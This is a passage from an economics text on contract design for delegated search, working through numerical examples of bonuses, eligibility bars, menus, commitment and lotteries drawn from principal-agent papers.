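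| Round | She accepts options worth at least | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.020 |

The bonus falls because the agent's task gets easier. The principal nets 0.72, which is again the first-best for a search with these limits. Zorc and colleagues prove that she reaches the first-best whenever the agent doesn't mind risk.

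If the agent dislikes risk, paying him with a bonus he seldom earns is expensive, because he wants extra money for the uncertainty. The principal then sets a lower bar than she would if she searched herself. If acceptable finds are rare enough, no bonus, however large, will make him search, because a small chance of a huge sum doesn't make up for the effort he would probably waste.

Risk also determines how she should pay when the contract can't mention x, for example because no court could judge how good a candidate is. Early in the search, she should pay a small bonus for every option the agent brings, even if she turns it down. Later, she should pay a larger bonus only for options she accepts. She is choosy early on, so paying only on acceptance would expose the agent to a lot of risk. Towards the end she accepts most options, so paying only on acceptance adds little risk and saves her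 from evaluating options she doesn't want. Outside the model, though, a recruiter can earn the early bonus by sending any name he likes.

Simpler contracts can be much worse than the best one. Zorc and colleagues consider a principal who offers a single flat bonus on acceptance, or a single percentage of the option's value, for the whole search. They construct cases in which neither contract gets the agent to search, while the best contract earns her an arbitrarily large amount. The flat bonus fails because she won't accept an option worth less than the bonus. A small bonus doesn't cover the agent's effort, and a large one makes her refuse most of what he finds, so he won't risk searching. The percentage fails when most options are worth little, because a share of a poor option doesn't cover the effort of finding it.

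### When the agent also knows the market

So far both sides have known the distribution of x. Suppose instead that the recruiter knows whether the market is good or poor, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. In a good market, x is uniform between 0 and 1, as before. In a poor market, each draw has a three-in-four chance of being worthless and is otherwise uniform between 0 and 1.

If the firm knew whether the market was good or poor, it would tailor the contract to each. In a good market it would set the bar at 0.8 and the bonus at 0.1, and net 0.8. In a poor market it would set the bar at 0.6. One draw in ten reaches that bar, so the bonus would be 0.2 and the firm would net 0.6. Its average over the two markets would be 0.7, which is the first-best.

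The firm could also get 0.7 if it didn't know the market but could see every draw. It would pay the recruiter 0.02 per draw and ask him which market he was in. He would break even whatever he answered, so he would have no reason to lie. Ulbricht uses this argument to show that hidden information alone does no harm, as the bonus contract shows for hidden effort.

Neither remedy works when the firm can't see the draws and also doesn't know whether the market is good or poor. It can't pay for each draw because it can't count them. If it offers the two bonus contracts and lets the recruiter choose, he picks the one for a poor market even when the market is good. In a good market he needs only 2.5 draws on average to reach the 0.6 that contract requires, so he spends 0.05, collects 0.2 and gains 0.15. He would gain nothing from the other contract.

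The firm can make him choose honestly by raising the good-market bonus from 0.1 to 0.25, so that in a good market he gains 0.15 from either contract. The firm then nets 0.65 in a good market and 0.6 in a poor one, an average of 0.625. It can earn more by lowering the bar in the poor market. A lower bar needs a smaller bonus, which makes the poor-market contract less tempting to a recruiter in a good market, so the firm can pay him less there too. The best bar for the poor market is 0.47.

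| Market | Bar if the firm knew the market | Bar in the best menu | Bonus in the best menu | Firm's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Poor | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The firm deliberately lets search stop too early in the poor market, which loses it 0.016 there but saves it 0.037 in the good one and brings its average to 0.635. Ulbricht proves that, across a range of possible markets, search stops too early in all but the best. The best market is the exception because there is no better market whose agent could pretend to be in it. In the worst markets, the principal may do best to ask for a single draw and accept whatever it turns up.

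The recruiter's choice from the menu reveals the market. If he picks the bar of 0.8, he gives up any payment for a candidate worth 0.7, which he would do only in a good market. Ulbricht shows that each contract on the menu should pay a flat bonus. In many trades, a good market produces more finds far above the bar as well as more that clear it. A payment that rose with x would then be worth more to an agent hiding a good market, and the principal would have to pay him more to be honest.

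With only two markets, the firm could get the same result without a menu by announcing one schedule that pays 0.113 for a candidate worth at least 0.47 and 0.213 for one worth at least 0.8. Ulbricht proves that with a whole range of markets, a single schedule always costs more than the menu. To make the agent stop at the right place in every market, his payment has to rise continuously with the candidate's value, which the flat bonuses were meant to avoid.

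The same interaction appears when the agent is testing whether one idea works rather than drawing new ones. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies an agent who privately knows his ability and whose effort the principal can't see. Her best plan typically has a low-ability agent give up too early, although neither hidden ability nor hidden effort would cause this on its own. She can carry it out by selling him the project and promising to buy back any success at a price that depends on the date.

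### Screening without payments

Purchasing staff on fixed salaries get no bonus for finding a low price and would like to finish each search quickly. Bajoori and Wirtz study such an employee, who looks for the lowest price and knows whether prices are generally high or low. If the principal sets a lenient price limit for a high-price market and a strict one for a low-price market, the employee always reports high prices. Their menu of rules prevents this by requiring a minimum number of offers only from an employee who reports high prices.

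The two markets above show how this works if the recruiter is an employee and the firm counts each draw as a delay worth 0.02. In a good market he needs five draws on average to reach 0.8 but only 2.5 to reach 0.6, so he claims the market is poor to get the lower bar. Suppose the firm lets him use the 0.6 bar only if he presents at least five candidates, from whom it takes the best. Lying in a good market then takes 5.2 draws on average, slightly more than telling the truth, so he has no reason to lie. In a poor market he needs 10.9 draws on average with the 0.6 bar and the five-candidate minimum, and 20 with the 0.8 bar, so he is honest there too.

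The firm loses little by this. In the poor market the search runs slightly too long, but the firm often has several good candidates to choose from, and it nets 0.588 instead of 0.6. Averaged over the two markets, it nets 0.694, compared with a first-best of 0.7. A single rule for both markets, with a bar that falls as the search goes on, would net about 0.687.

The single rule does better than the menu when the markets are more alike, because the menu then has the firm pay for information that hardly changes what it wants. If only half the draws in the poor market were worthless, even a fixed bar for both markets would give 0.755, while the menu with a minimum of five candidates would give 0.750.

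Many organisations require several offers for expensive purchases, usually to prevent collusion with a favourite supplier. Bajoori and Wirtz's model gives another reason to require them, even when nobody is taking bribes.

Payments also change how the principal should set the bars. In their best menu, which has no payments, she makes the bar for the difficult market stricter than she would if she knew the market, and the bar for the easy market more lenient. Both changes make honesty more attractive to an agent in an easy market. Ulbricht's principal, who can pay, instead makes the bar for the difficult market more lenient, because a stricter bar would require a larger bonus, which would attract agents from easier markets.

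### Sitting on a find

An agent who earns money while he searches may not want the search to end. Paying him by the draw is the simplest way to create this problem. If each draw costs him 0.02, he never wants to stop when the principal pays 0.021 per draw, and he wants to stop at once when she pays 0.019. Bajoori and Wirtz give this as a reason to avoid payments altogether, and add that an overpaid agent would try to make his offers look worse than they are.

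The flat bonus in the benchmark avoids the problem because the agent earns nothing until he delivers. An agent without money is a harder case, since the principal gives him 0.02 each round to search with. If she promised him 0.15 for success in any of the six rounds, he could find a candidate worth 0.6 in the first round, hide the candidate, pocket the money for the next five rounds, and collect the bonus in the sixth, for a total of 0.25. With the falling bonuses he gains nothing by waiting, because presenting the candidate now earns him 0.15, and presenting the candidate in the next round earns him 0.13 plus the 0.02 he pockets.

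In Zorc and colleagues' contract, the fee for each period equals what the agent could earn elsewhere, so he gains nothing by searching longer and doesn't mind whether the principal accepts his find or sends him back to look again. But the contract relies on the agent being unable to save a find for later. If the agent in the five-round example could store a candidate worth 0.6 from the first round, he could stop working in the second and collect 0.049 for that candidate in the third.

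Even an agent who hides nothing may put off the work. In *Dynamics of Delegated Search*, Rahmani and Ramachandran (2016) study a client who pays a design or advertising agency a fee for each of two rounds and a reward if she uses its solution. Suppose the second round is worth 2.5 to the agency and the reward is 5. Success in the second round gains the agency 5, but success in the first gains it only 2.5, because it gives up the second round. So it works harder in the second. They find that this delay can be worse if the client may keep searching after she gets an acceptable solution, since an early success is then less likely to earn the reward. If she doesn't tell the agency how good the first solution was, it may spread its effort more evenly.

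In a real case reported under invented names, an Indian insurer hired an agency to make a television commercial within about ten weeks and required that at least 60 per cent of viewers remember the brand. The agency's early attempts fell short. As the deadline approached, it put more talented people on the job and succeeded in the second round. This fits the model, though an agency that had tried its best the first time might have done the same.

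The problem is harder if the principal can't commit to a long contract. In *Search Agency* (Lewis and Ottaviani, 2008), she makes a new short-term offer each period to an agent without wealth, and can see neither his effort nor his progress. She can't credibly threaten to dismiss him for being slow or to pay less for a late find, because she would not want to do it when the time came. Her pay for the next step depends on how eager she thinks he is to continue, so he has a reason to control what she learns.

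A discovery can simplify further work. A chemist who has found a promising compound, for example, can test variants of it more easily. If the principal knew about the compound, she would offer him less for the next result, so he would rather hide it. Lewis and Ottaviani show that she can get him to disclose it by paying him enough when he does to make up for the lower pay that follows. The search then goes as fast and as far as it would if she could watch his progress.

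In other cases a discovery makes the agent less eager. A researcher who has learned what he wanted from a project has less reason to go on, so the principal has to offer more for the next result. Paying for disclosure no longer solves the problem, because an agent who has the final result can reveal a small part of it, wait for her to raise the reward, and then reveal more. She suspects he may be doing this, so she delays the increase until she is convinced that he needs it. As a result, discoveries reach her late, and she pays more for them than she would if she could see his progress.

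## How can payments direct the search and draw out what it found?

An agent without favourites needs a bonus only to make him search. If the agent has favourites, a bonus can also change where he looks first. Take the version of the recruiter example in which checking the star costs him 0.05. The star's reservation price for him is 0.5 and the steady candidate's is 2, so he never checks the star if he can place the steady candidate. Now suppose that the firm accepts both candidates and promises him 1.5 if it hires the star. The star is then worth 2.5 to him, and its reservation price rises to 2.5 − 0.05/0.1 = 2, level with the steady candidate's. If he settles the tie in the firm's favour, he checks the star first and falls back on the steady candidate. The firm gets

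0.1 × (10 − 1.5) + 0.9 × 1 = 1.75,

compared with 1 under the best rule for accepting and refusing, and 1.85 if it searched for itself and paid for the look.

On average the bonus costs the firm 0.15. Of this, 0.05 covers the recruiter's effort. The other 0.1 compensates him for the one time in ten that he places the star, whom he values at 1, instead of the steady candidate, whom he values at 2. He ends up exactly as well off as before, so the whole gain goes to the firm.

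The size of the bonus depends on the recruiter's tastes, his effort and the odds, but not on what the star is worth to the firm. A firm that valued the star at 100 would offer the same 1.5. The star's value affects only whether the bonus is worth offering. If the recruiter valued the steady candidate at 9.5, he would need a bonus of 9, and after paying it the firm would gain no more from the star than from the steady candidate.

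A bonus that is too small has no effect. If the firm offers 1.4, the recruiter still stops at the steady candidate and the firm gets 1, whereas a bonus of 1.6 gives the firm 1.74.

A bonus can also make the agent look at options that he would ignore under any eligible set. In the example with a star worth 100 that costs 0.2 to check, the firm can get only 1 by choosing an eligible set, while the first-best is 10.7. A bonus of 3 makes him check the star first and gives the firm 10.6. Paying half of his costs gives the firm 9.9 and requires it to know whether he looked, whereas the bonus only requires it to see whom it hires.

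### A payment for each possible find

The general version of this problem comes from Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior (2025), in *Designing Exploration Contracts*. The agent faces Weitzman's closed boxes, but each prize has a value x for the principal and a value y for him. The principal sees only the prize he picks and the box it came from. Before he starts, she announces a payment t for each possible prize in each box, and t can't be negative. Each prize is then worth y + t to him, so he faces a new box problem with reservation prices given by

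E[(y + t − z)⁺] = c.

A higher payment for a box moves it up the agent's search order and can also make him stop when he finds its prize. The principal wants a better order and better stopping decisions without paying too much.

The principal usually does best to raise a reservation price until it just equals another, as in the recruiter example, so ties are common. When many boxes tie, the agent may be indifferent among a huge number of orders in which to open them, even though these orders are worth different amounts to her. By assumption, he picks the order she likes best, and Hoefer and colleagues show how to find it quickly.

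The best contract can be computed in four cases. In the first, the principal has to pay the agent the same share of x, the prize's value to her, whichever prize he proposes. As the share rises, his behaviour changes only at certain critical values. Raising the share between these values only costs her more, so she need only compare the critical values, and there are few enough to check them all. In the recruiter example, the recruiter switches to checking the star first when his share reaches one sixth. The firm then keeps five sixths of 1.9, or 1.58. This is less than 1.75 because the firm also pays him a sixth of the value of the steady candidate, whom he would have proposed for nothing.

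In the second case, the agent cares only about payments and effort. The debt contract that gave the principal the first-best with identical draws then also works when the boxes differ. She keeps each prize up to the reservation price that its box has for her, and pays him the rest. In the research department's example, the reservation prices were 70 for box A and 140 for box B, so she would pay 30 for the 100 in A and 100 for the 240 in B. On average, each payment covers the cost of opening its box. If the agent opens B first, she nets 78, the same as under Weitzman's rule. But he is indifferent about the order, and she would net only 71 if he opened A first. Raising the payment for the 240 to 101 would make him prefer to open B first, and would cost her 0.2 on average.

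In the third case, each box holds either one prize or nothing, like the two candidates. The reservation price is then t + y − c/p, so each extra unit of payment raises it by one unit. Hoefer and colleagues take the boxes one by one, starting with the agent's favourite, and check whether the principal gains by raising each box's reservation price to match that of a box already placed. They prove that these separate decisions together give the best contract, so the principal never has to revise an earlier one.

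The fourth case has identical boxes with a single prize that the principal values, and its solution is odd. Suppose a recruiter can look at ten people, at a cost of 0.1 each. Each person has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 2 to the firm and nothing to him, and a one-in-ten chance of being worth 2 to him and nothing to the firm. Otherwise the person is worth nothing to either. If he finds someone for the firm, a payment of 1 is just enough to make him stop and propose that person. Without a payment, he keeps looking for someone worth 2 to him, and proposes the firm's candidate only if that search fails.

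Early in the search, he would probably find a favourite among the people he hasn't yet seen, so the firm should pay. Near the end he probably won't, so the firm does better to pay nothing and risk that he finds one. The best contract pays 1 for any of the first three people and nothing for the other seven, although all ten are alike beforehand. It gives the firm 0.52 on average, compared with 0.45 if it always pays and 0.48 if it never does.

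The firm in this model can't refuse anyone. If it could refuse people who are useless to it, the recruiter's only reward would be the payment. The firm would then pay 1 for any suitable person and get 0.65. A principal who can refuse proposals should therefore combine payments with an eligible set. The two-phase contract suits cases where the agent can benefit from what he finds without the principal's approval, such as a company scientist who stops looking for a product once he has a result he can publish.

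Outside these cases, no one knows whether there is always a fast way to find the best contract. The textbook method compares everything the agent might do, but here he can open ten boxes in 3.6 million different orders. When a box holds several prizes, each payment affects both when the agent opens that box and when he stops searching, so the principal can't set the payments one box at a time. It is also unknown whether she could ever gain by paying more for a prize than it is worth to her, though she doesn't need to in any of the solved cases.

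### Paying for the best of several attempts

*Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) presents a closely related model. The agent makes one attempt after another and delivers the best result, like a freelance data scientist who tests several methods and shows the client only the most effective. The agent has no preferences of his own among the options, and his payment depends on the result but not on the attempt that produced it.

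This restriction can reduce the principal's payoff. Suppose two attempts each have an even chance of producing a result worth 100. One costs the agent 10 and the other costs him 30, and he makes the expensive attempt only if the cheap one fails. If the principal can pay by attempt, she offers 20 for success with the cheap one and 60 for success with the expensive one, and nets 50 on average, which is the first-best. If she has to pay the same for both, she can offer 60 and net 30, or offer 20 and net 40, in which case the agent makes only the cheap attempt.

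Ezra and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best contract when there are only a few possible results, and leave the general case open. They also show that even with three possible results, the best overall contract can earn the principal more than the best plain-percentage contract by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of attempts available.

All of this assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If they don't, Ezra and colleagues prove that even getting within a fixed factor of the best contract is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm to exist. This holds even if the project can only succeed or fail. The problem is hard because several methods may work in the same circumstances, so the value of trying another depends on which circumstances the failed ones have ruled out.

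### Paying or refusing

The model Armstrong and Vickers published in 2010, unlike their 2008 manuscript, covers a principal who can pay the agent for a good choice. How much she can gain from paying depends on how well she does by refusing proposals. In their uniform example with four projects on average, the best bar already gives head office 0.50 out of a first-best of 0.57, so no payment scheme could add more than 0.07. In the two-candidate example, refusing gets the firm nothing extra and a bonus adds 0.75. Payments are therefore most useful when the agent's favourite is a decent fallback that the principal doesn't want to rule out.

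A fixed fee affects which projects the principal should accept, even though it gives the agent no reason to choose one project over another. Armstrong and Vickers consider a principal who hires the agent before he knows what projects he will have. He will accept a smaller fee if he expects to enjoy the projects, so any enjoyment she allows him saves her the same amount in pay. She should therefore give his payoff the same weight as her own (α = 1) when she sets her rule. For example, a head office that bans the projects its managers like best may have to pay higher salaries.

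### When the news is bad

So far the agent has been paid for delivering an option. But sometimes a search is useful because it shows that an option is bad. A house buyer hires an inspector partly so that he can tell her not to buy. If he gets paid only when she buys, he has little reason to look hard for defects.

Chade and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard*, study a principal who finds the options herself and pays an agent to evaluate them. An option is good with probability q. The agent reports a pass or a fail, and more effort makes his report more reliable. She sees the report but not the effort. She can't base his pay on how the option turns out, since a flaw such as a leaking roof may take years to show. He can't lie about the result, because others could repeat his tests, but he can be careless. His pay can't be negative.

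The principal should pay a bonus for whichever report careful work makes more likely. Suppose a careless house inspector's report is no better than a coin toss, a careful one's is right 90 per cent of the time, and the inspector would need $120 to make up for the extra effort of being careful. If only 20 per cent of houses are sound, a careful inspector fails 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of them and a careless one fails 50 per cent. A bonus for failing a house therefore rewards care, whereas a bonus for passing one would reward carelessness. The bonus for a fail must be at least $500, because care raises the chance of earning it by 24 percentage points and that increase must be worth at least $120.

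| Share of houses that are sound | Report that earns the bonus | Its frequency with care | Bonus needed | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Fail | 74 per cent | $500 | $370 |
| 40 per cent | Fail | 58 per cent | $1,500 | $870 |
| 45 per cent | Fail | 54 per cent | $3,000 | $1,620 |
| 50 per cent | Neither works | 50 per cent | None is enough | |
| 80 per cent | Pass | 74 per cent | $500 | $370 |

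In general, let effort raise the chance that a good option passes in proportion to β_h, and lower the chance that a bad option passes in proportion to β_l. Bad news earns the reward when

q < β_l / (β_l + β_h).

In the table, β_h and β_l are equal, so the threshold is one half. If care only helps the inspector catch bad houses, because sound ones pass anyway, β_h is zero and the threshold is 1. The buyer should then always pay for a fail, however good the houses generally are. If care only helps him recognise good houses, she should always pay for a pass.

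At the threshold, careful and careless inspectors pass the same share of houses, so the buyer can't infer effort from the report and no bonus can induce care. Close to the threshold, a bonus can induce care but costs more than the careful report is worth. Chade and Kovrijnykh point out that the principal may then do without an expert just when his information would be very valuable. This range can be narrow. Suppose the buyer would gain $60,000 from a sound house and lose $60,000 on an unsound one. If half of the houses are sound, a careful report is worth $24,000 to her. She would give up on the inspector only if the share of sound houses were within about a third of a percentage point of one half.

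This contract rewards the inspector for confirming what the buyer already suspected, since she pays for a fail when most houses are bad. Chade and Kovrijnykh contrast it with Szalay's model, in which the agent wants the right decision, only he sees what he has learned, and the best contract rewards unexpected news. If the inspector could invent defects, the buyer would be unwise to pay him for finding them.

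When a buyer has a series of houses inspected, she does better to pay the inspector only when she buys one. Failing a house then earns him nothing right away but raises what he can expect to be paid later, so he still has a reason to report defects.

A recruiter both finds candidates and checks them. A bonus on hiring always rewards him for finding better people, but it rewards careful checking only if q is above the threshold. Chade and Kovrijnykh therefore predict that one bonus can serve both purposes only when his search makes the pool good enough. If most of his candidates are still unsuitable, the bonus also rewards him for overlooking their faults.

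### When she has only his word

An adviser often can't prove what he has learned. Suppose a firm asks him whether to invest in a project. He can learn whether its chance of success is 0.8 or 0.2, which are equally likely beforehand, by spending effort worth 15 to him. If the firm pays him only when the project succeeds, he always recommends it, since a small chance of a bonus is better than none. The firm therefore has to pay him for advising against it too.

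The cheapest non-negative payments that work are 100 for a success and 50 for advice not to invest. If the agent learns that the chance of success is 0.8, he expects 80 from recommending the project. If he learns that it is 0.2, he expects only 20 and takes the 50 instead. He makes 65 on average if he does the work and 50 if he guesses, and the difference of 15 just covers his effort. The payment for advising against the project has to be exactly 50. Without looking, he would do better to recommend the project if that payment were 40 and to reject it if the payment were 60.

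If the firm could fine him, it would pay far less. Suppose he gets 50 for a success, pays 50 for a failure, and gets nothing for advising against the project. A guess earns him nothing on average, and doing the work earns him 0.5 × (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50) = 15, which exactly covers his effort. So the firm pays 15 on average instead of 65. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2025), in *Buying Opinions*, prove more generally that a principal who buys unverifiable findings from an agent who doesn't mind risk can reach the first-best if she can penalize him heavily enough. She can also reach it without large penalties if she doesn't ask him to learn too much, or if learning takes him little enough effort. If he dislikes risk, she can't reach it.

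### When he already has a hunch

An expert may know something before he starts looking, and may also choose where to look. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) studies how to pay such an expert for proof. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to put a question in a test for AI systems. The expert has a private estimate of the chance that the question is flawed. He tells the firm this estimate, then looks either for proof that the question is flawed or for proof that it is sound. More effort makes him more likely to find the proof if it exists. He can hide proof he finds but can't fake it.

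The firm wants him to look for proof of whichever he thinks less likely, a flaw or soundness. If he puts the chance of a flaw at 30 per cent, the firm will include the question unless it learns of a flaw. Suppose he works hard enough to find proof half the time when it exists. If he looks for a flaw, he cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 30 to 15 per cent. If he looks for proof of soundness with the same effort, the firm includes the question whether he finds it or not, so the chance stays at 30 per cent.

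No set of payments can send every expert to the less likely place. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a flaw at 30 per cent and another puts it at 70 per cent. The firm would like to offer the first a bonus F for proof of a flaw and the second a bonus S for proof of soundness. But the first expert could pretend to be the second and look for soundness, where he thinks his chance of success is 7/3 as high. To keep him honest, F must be at least 7/3 times S. By the same argument, keeping the second expert honest requires S to be at least 7/3 times F, and no positive bonuses can meet both conditions.

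Paying an expert when he shows no proof doesn't solve this. If the firm adds such a payment to one expert's contract to keep him honest, that contract becomes more tempting to the other expert. Zou proves that under any contract, the experts who look for a flaw must assign a flaw at least as high a probability as the experts who look for soundness do.

The best contract in Zou's model pays the expert nothing for silence, though the firm is allowed to pay for it. His effort depends on how much more he gets for proof than for silence, so paying for silence would raise the firm's costs without giving him a reason to work. The adviser in the investment example needed a payment for saying no because he had no proof to offer.

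The best bonuses don't depend on the estimate the expert reports, although the firm uses that estimate to decide what to do. If full effort costs the expert less than about 5 per cent of what a wrong decision costs the firm, the firm should pay the same for proof of a flaw as for proof that there is none. Each expert then looks for whichever he thinks more likely. The firm would rather he looked for the less likely one, but he works hard enough that finding nothing is still informative. If an expert thinks a flaw is 70 per cent likely and his search would find 90 per cent of flaws, finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to 19 per cent.

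If effort costs more than that, the firm should pay for only one kind of proof, say of a flaw, even though it cares equally about both mistakes. Experts who think the question is probably sound then look for a flaw, which is the less likely finding, as the firm wants. The others also look for a flaw, which they consider the more likely finding. At the effort cost where the firm switches to this scheme, the bonus rises from 0.161 to 0.185 of the cost of a wrong decision, but the chance that the firm has to pay it falls from 73 to 45 per cent.

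When full effort costs more than about 14 per cent of the loss from a wrong decision, the best bonus drops suddenly from about 0.35 to 0.08. All experts then search less, and some of their work is useless. If full effort costs 20 per cent, for example, an expert who thinks a flaw is more than 52.5 per cent likely still looks for one and collects the bonus if he finds it, although the firm would leave the question out either way. The firm can't stop paying him without also losing the experts whose discoveries would change its decision.

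## What is the principal's commitment worth?

The rules that serve the principal best are often ones she will later want to break. They require her to refuse options that are better than nothing or, when searching takes effort, to accept some that are bad for her.

Suppose that looking is free and the star is available with probability 0.2. The first-best payoff is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. A firm that commits to hiring only the star gets 0.2 × 10 = 2. A firm that can't commit gets half that, 1, because the recruiter expects it to take the steady candidate whenever he reports no star.

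If the star were available with probability 0.05, the firm would accept both candidates anyway, so committing to a fixed rule would be worth nothing. In Armstrong and Vickers's uniform example, a principal who can't hold to her bar accepts everything that is good for her. Commitment raises her payoff by 5 per cent if the agent has two options on average, by 16 per cent if he has four and by 85 per cent if he has fifty. Commitment matters even more when each look takes the agent effort worth 0.3. If he expects her to refuse whatever is bad for her, he doesn't search at all, so she owes the whole 0.44 she gets from the best rule to her promise to accept some options that are bad for her.

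### Accepting by lottery

A firm that can commit to a lottery does even better. If it accepts the steady candidate with probability just under one half, the recruiter still proposes the star whenever he can, and the firm gets about 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4.

In an example from Armstrong and Vickers, the agent has exactly two projects. Each is equally likely to be good, worth 1 to the principal and 0.5 to the agent, or poor, worth 0.1 to her and 0.9 to him. He has at least one good project three times out of four, so accepting only good ones gives her 0.75 on average. If she also accepts a poor one with probability 0.5, proposing it gives him only 0.45 on average, so he still proposes a good one if he has it. In the remaining quarter of cases, she then gets 0.05 on average instead of nothing.

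A web note inspired by *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance* gives an example with two projects. The first is always feasible and is worth 10 to the principal and 9 to the agent. The second is feasible with probability 0.7 and is worth 100 to her and 7 to him. If she always accepts the second project, she can accept the first with probability up to 7/9 without giving him a reason to propose it instead when both are feasible.

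| Example | No commitment | Best fixed rule | Best lottery | First-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star and steady candidate | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Projects worth 1 and 0.1 to her | 0.325 | 0.75 | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| Projects worth 100 and 10 to her | 10 | 70 | 72.3 | 73 |

In all three cases, most of the gain from commitment comes from refusing the agent's favourite outright. The lottery recovers some of the value lost by that refusal.

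The lottery requires the principal to know the agent's tastes, which a star-only rule does not. Suppose the firm hires the steady candidate 49 per cent of the time, but the recruiter values the star at 0.9 instead of 1. A 49 per cent chance of placing the steady candidate is worth 0.98 to him, so he proposes the steady candidate every time, and the firm gets 0.49, less than it would get with no commitment. A cautious firm might set the probability at 0.4, which yields 2.32 as long as the recruiter values the star at more than 0.8.

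A lottery also takes a stronger kind of commitment. Anyone who learns that a star-only firm has hired a steady candidate knows that it broke its rule, but the same hire under a lottery could be legitimate. If a steady candidate loses the draw, the firm would still rather hire him than leave the post empty, and it can do so and claim that he won. Even five such hires in a row wouldn't prove cheating, because an honest firm would make them about 3% of the time. Armstrong and Vickers find it hard to imagine a principal committing to such a scheme in practice.

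The lottery also fails if the agent can propose again after a refusal. The recruiter then proposes the steady candidate first, since he can still propose the star if the firm refuses. The firm gets 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.51, less than the 2 it gets by always refusing the steady candidate. Armstrong and Vickers show that a lottery never beats a fixed rule if the agent keeps his other projects. Instead of randomly accepting half of the options at some level of y, the principal could accept the better half for certain. So to gain from a lottery, the principal has to commit both to the odds and to hearing only one proposal.

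### Recommending what looks good

The firm in these examples can check what a candidate is worth. A principal who can't check has only the agent's recommendation, and if she also can't commit, he may recommend the wrong option even when they agree about which one is best. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies this case. In its model, the principal and agent get the same value from every project and differ only about the outside option, such as keeping the money, which is worth something to her and nothing to him.

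Their example has two projects, a risky one worth 1 or 7 and a safe one worth 4 or 6, with each project's two values equally likely. Only the agent, a division manager, knows the actual values. Suppose head office could get 5.2 by using the money elsewhere.

If the manager always recommended the better project, he would recommend the risky one when it was worth 7 and the safe one otherwise. A recommended safe project would be worth 4 or 6, an average of 5, so head office would refuse it and take the 5.2. The manager would then do better to recommend the risky project every time, even when it was worth 1.

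Some communication survives, but it is distorted. Head office accepts every risky project that he recommends and one safe project in four. If the risky project is worth 1 and the safe one 6, he recommends the safe one, because a quarter of 6 is more than 1. If the safe one is worth only 4, he gets 1 on average from either recommendation, and he recommends the risky one a third of the time. Recommending the risky project in this case is the pandering of the title. He panders only when the safe project is worth 4, so the safe projects he does recommend are worth exactly 5.2 on average, and head office is therefore willing to accept some of them.

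The manager panders towards the risky project, even though its average value is 4 and the safe project's is 5. The risky project must be worth 7 to beat the safe one, so it looks better than the safe one once he has ranked it first.

| What head office does | Its payoff |
|---|---|
| Takes the outside option without asking | 5.20 |
| Asks, then decides as it sees fit | 5.75 |
| Lets the manager decide | 6.00 |
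| Commits to accepting all risky projects and one safe project in four | 6.08 |
| First-best | 6.30 |

The second and fourth rows have the same acceptance odds. With commitment, however, head office doesn't have to believe that a safe project is worth 5.2 before accepting it, so the manager doesn't need to pander and can recommend the better project every time. Letting him decide also removes the pandering, but he then always spends the money. Che and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, letting the manager decide is better for head office than asking for his advice whenever he would pander. When he panders, head office is indifferent about the safe projects he recommends, so it loses nothing by accepting them all, and it gains because he stops distorting his recommendations.

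Without commitment, a better outside option can hurt the principal. If the money could earn 5.4 elsewhere instead of 5.2, the manager would have to pander more to make a safe project acceptable, and head office would get 5.57 instead of 5.75. If the money could earn more than 5.5 elsewhere, no recommendation would convince head office, so it would always take the outside option. With an outside option of 5.2, head office would pay up to 0.25 to give that option up, because it would then accept every recommendation and get 6. Che and colleagues compare giving up the outside option to burning ships.

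A less drastic remedy is to give the decision to an intermediary who values the outside option less than head office does but more than the manager does. Someone who values it at 5.01 would also accept one safe project in four, but would need very little pandering to do so. Head office would get 6.06, almost as much as with full commitment.

Che and colleagues also apply the model to academic hiring. A committee recommends a candidate to a dean, who has other uses for the money. If the committee always recommended the best candidate, the dean might reject everyone from a lower-ranked university. So the committee recommends such a candidate only if he is much better than the rival from a famous one, which gives him some chance of being hired. The dean doesn't learn of cases in which the candidate is only slightly better.

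When the projects can take a range of values, even the best commitment leaves some pandering, though less than without it. If the principal refuses the worse-looking project slightly more often, she saves money straight away. The agent's recommendation changes only when the two projects are almost equally good, so she loses little if it is wrong.

### Who has the last word

So far, only the agent has searched. If the principal can search too, she may find the project she likes best, and then she has no reason to approve a different one from the agent. Aghion and Tirole show that the prospect of being overruled discourages him from searching.

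In their model, the agent works for a fixed wage, and both sides look at the same projects. The principal's favourite project is worth x to her, and the agent's favourite is worth y to him. On average, she gets λx from his favourite and he gets κy from hers, where λ and κ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. He learns all the projects' values with probability e, at a cost to him of g_A(e), and she learns them with probability m, at a cost to her of g_P(m). Someone who has learned nothing won't pick a project at random, because some are very bad.

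If she has the last word, she picks her favourite when she has learned the values, and otherwise she approves his. Their payoffs are

hers: m x + (1 − m) e λx − g_P(m)

his: m κy + (1 − m) e y − g_A(e).

If he has the last word, he picks his favourite when he has learned the values, and otherwise he takes her suggestion:

hers: e λx + (1 − e) m x − g_P(m)

his: e y + (1 − e) m κy − g_A(e).

Each side works until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. The conditions for this are as follows.

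| Who has the last word | The agent's effort | The principal's effort |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | (1 − m) y = g_A′(e) | (1 − λe) x = g_P′(m) |
| The agent | (1 − κm) y = g_A′(e) | (1 − e) x = g_P′(m) |

When the principal can overrule the agent, his effort benefits him only if she hasn't learned the values herself, so he gains y with probability 1 − m. When she can't, his effort also benefits him if she has learned them, because he gets y instead of κy. He therefore works harder. She works less, which encourages him further.

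Suppose x and y are both 100, learning with probability m costs her 100m², and learning with probability e costs him 62.5e². The table shows the results for three levels of agreement.

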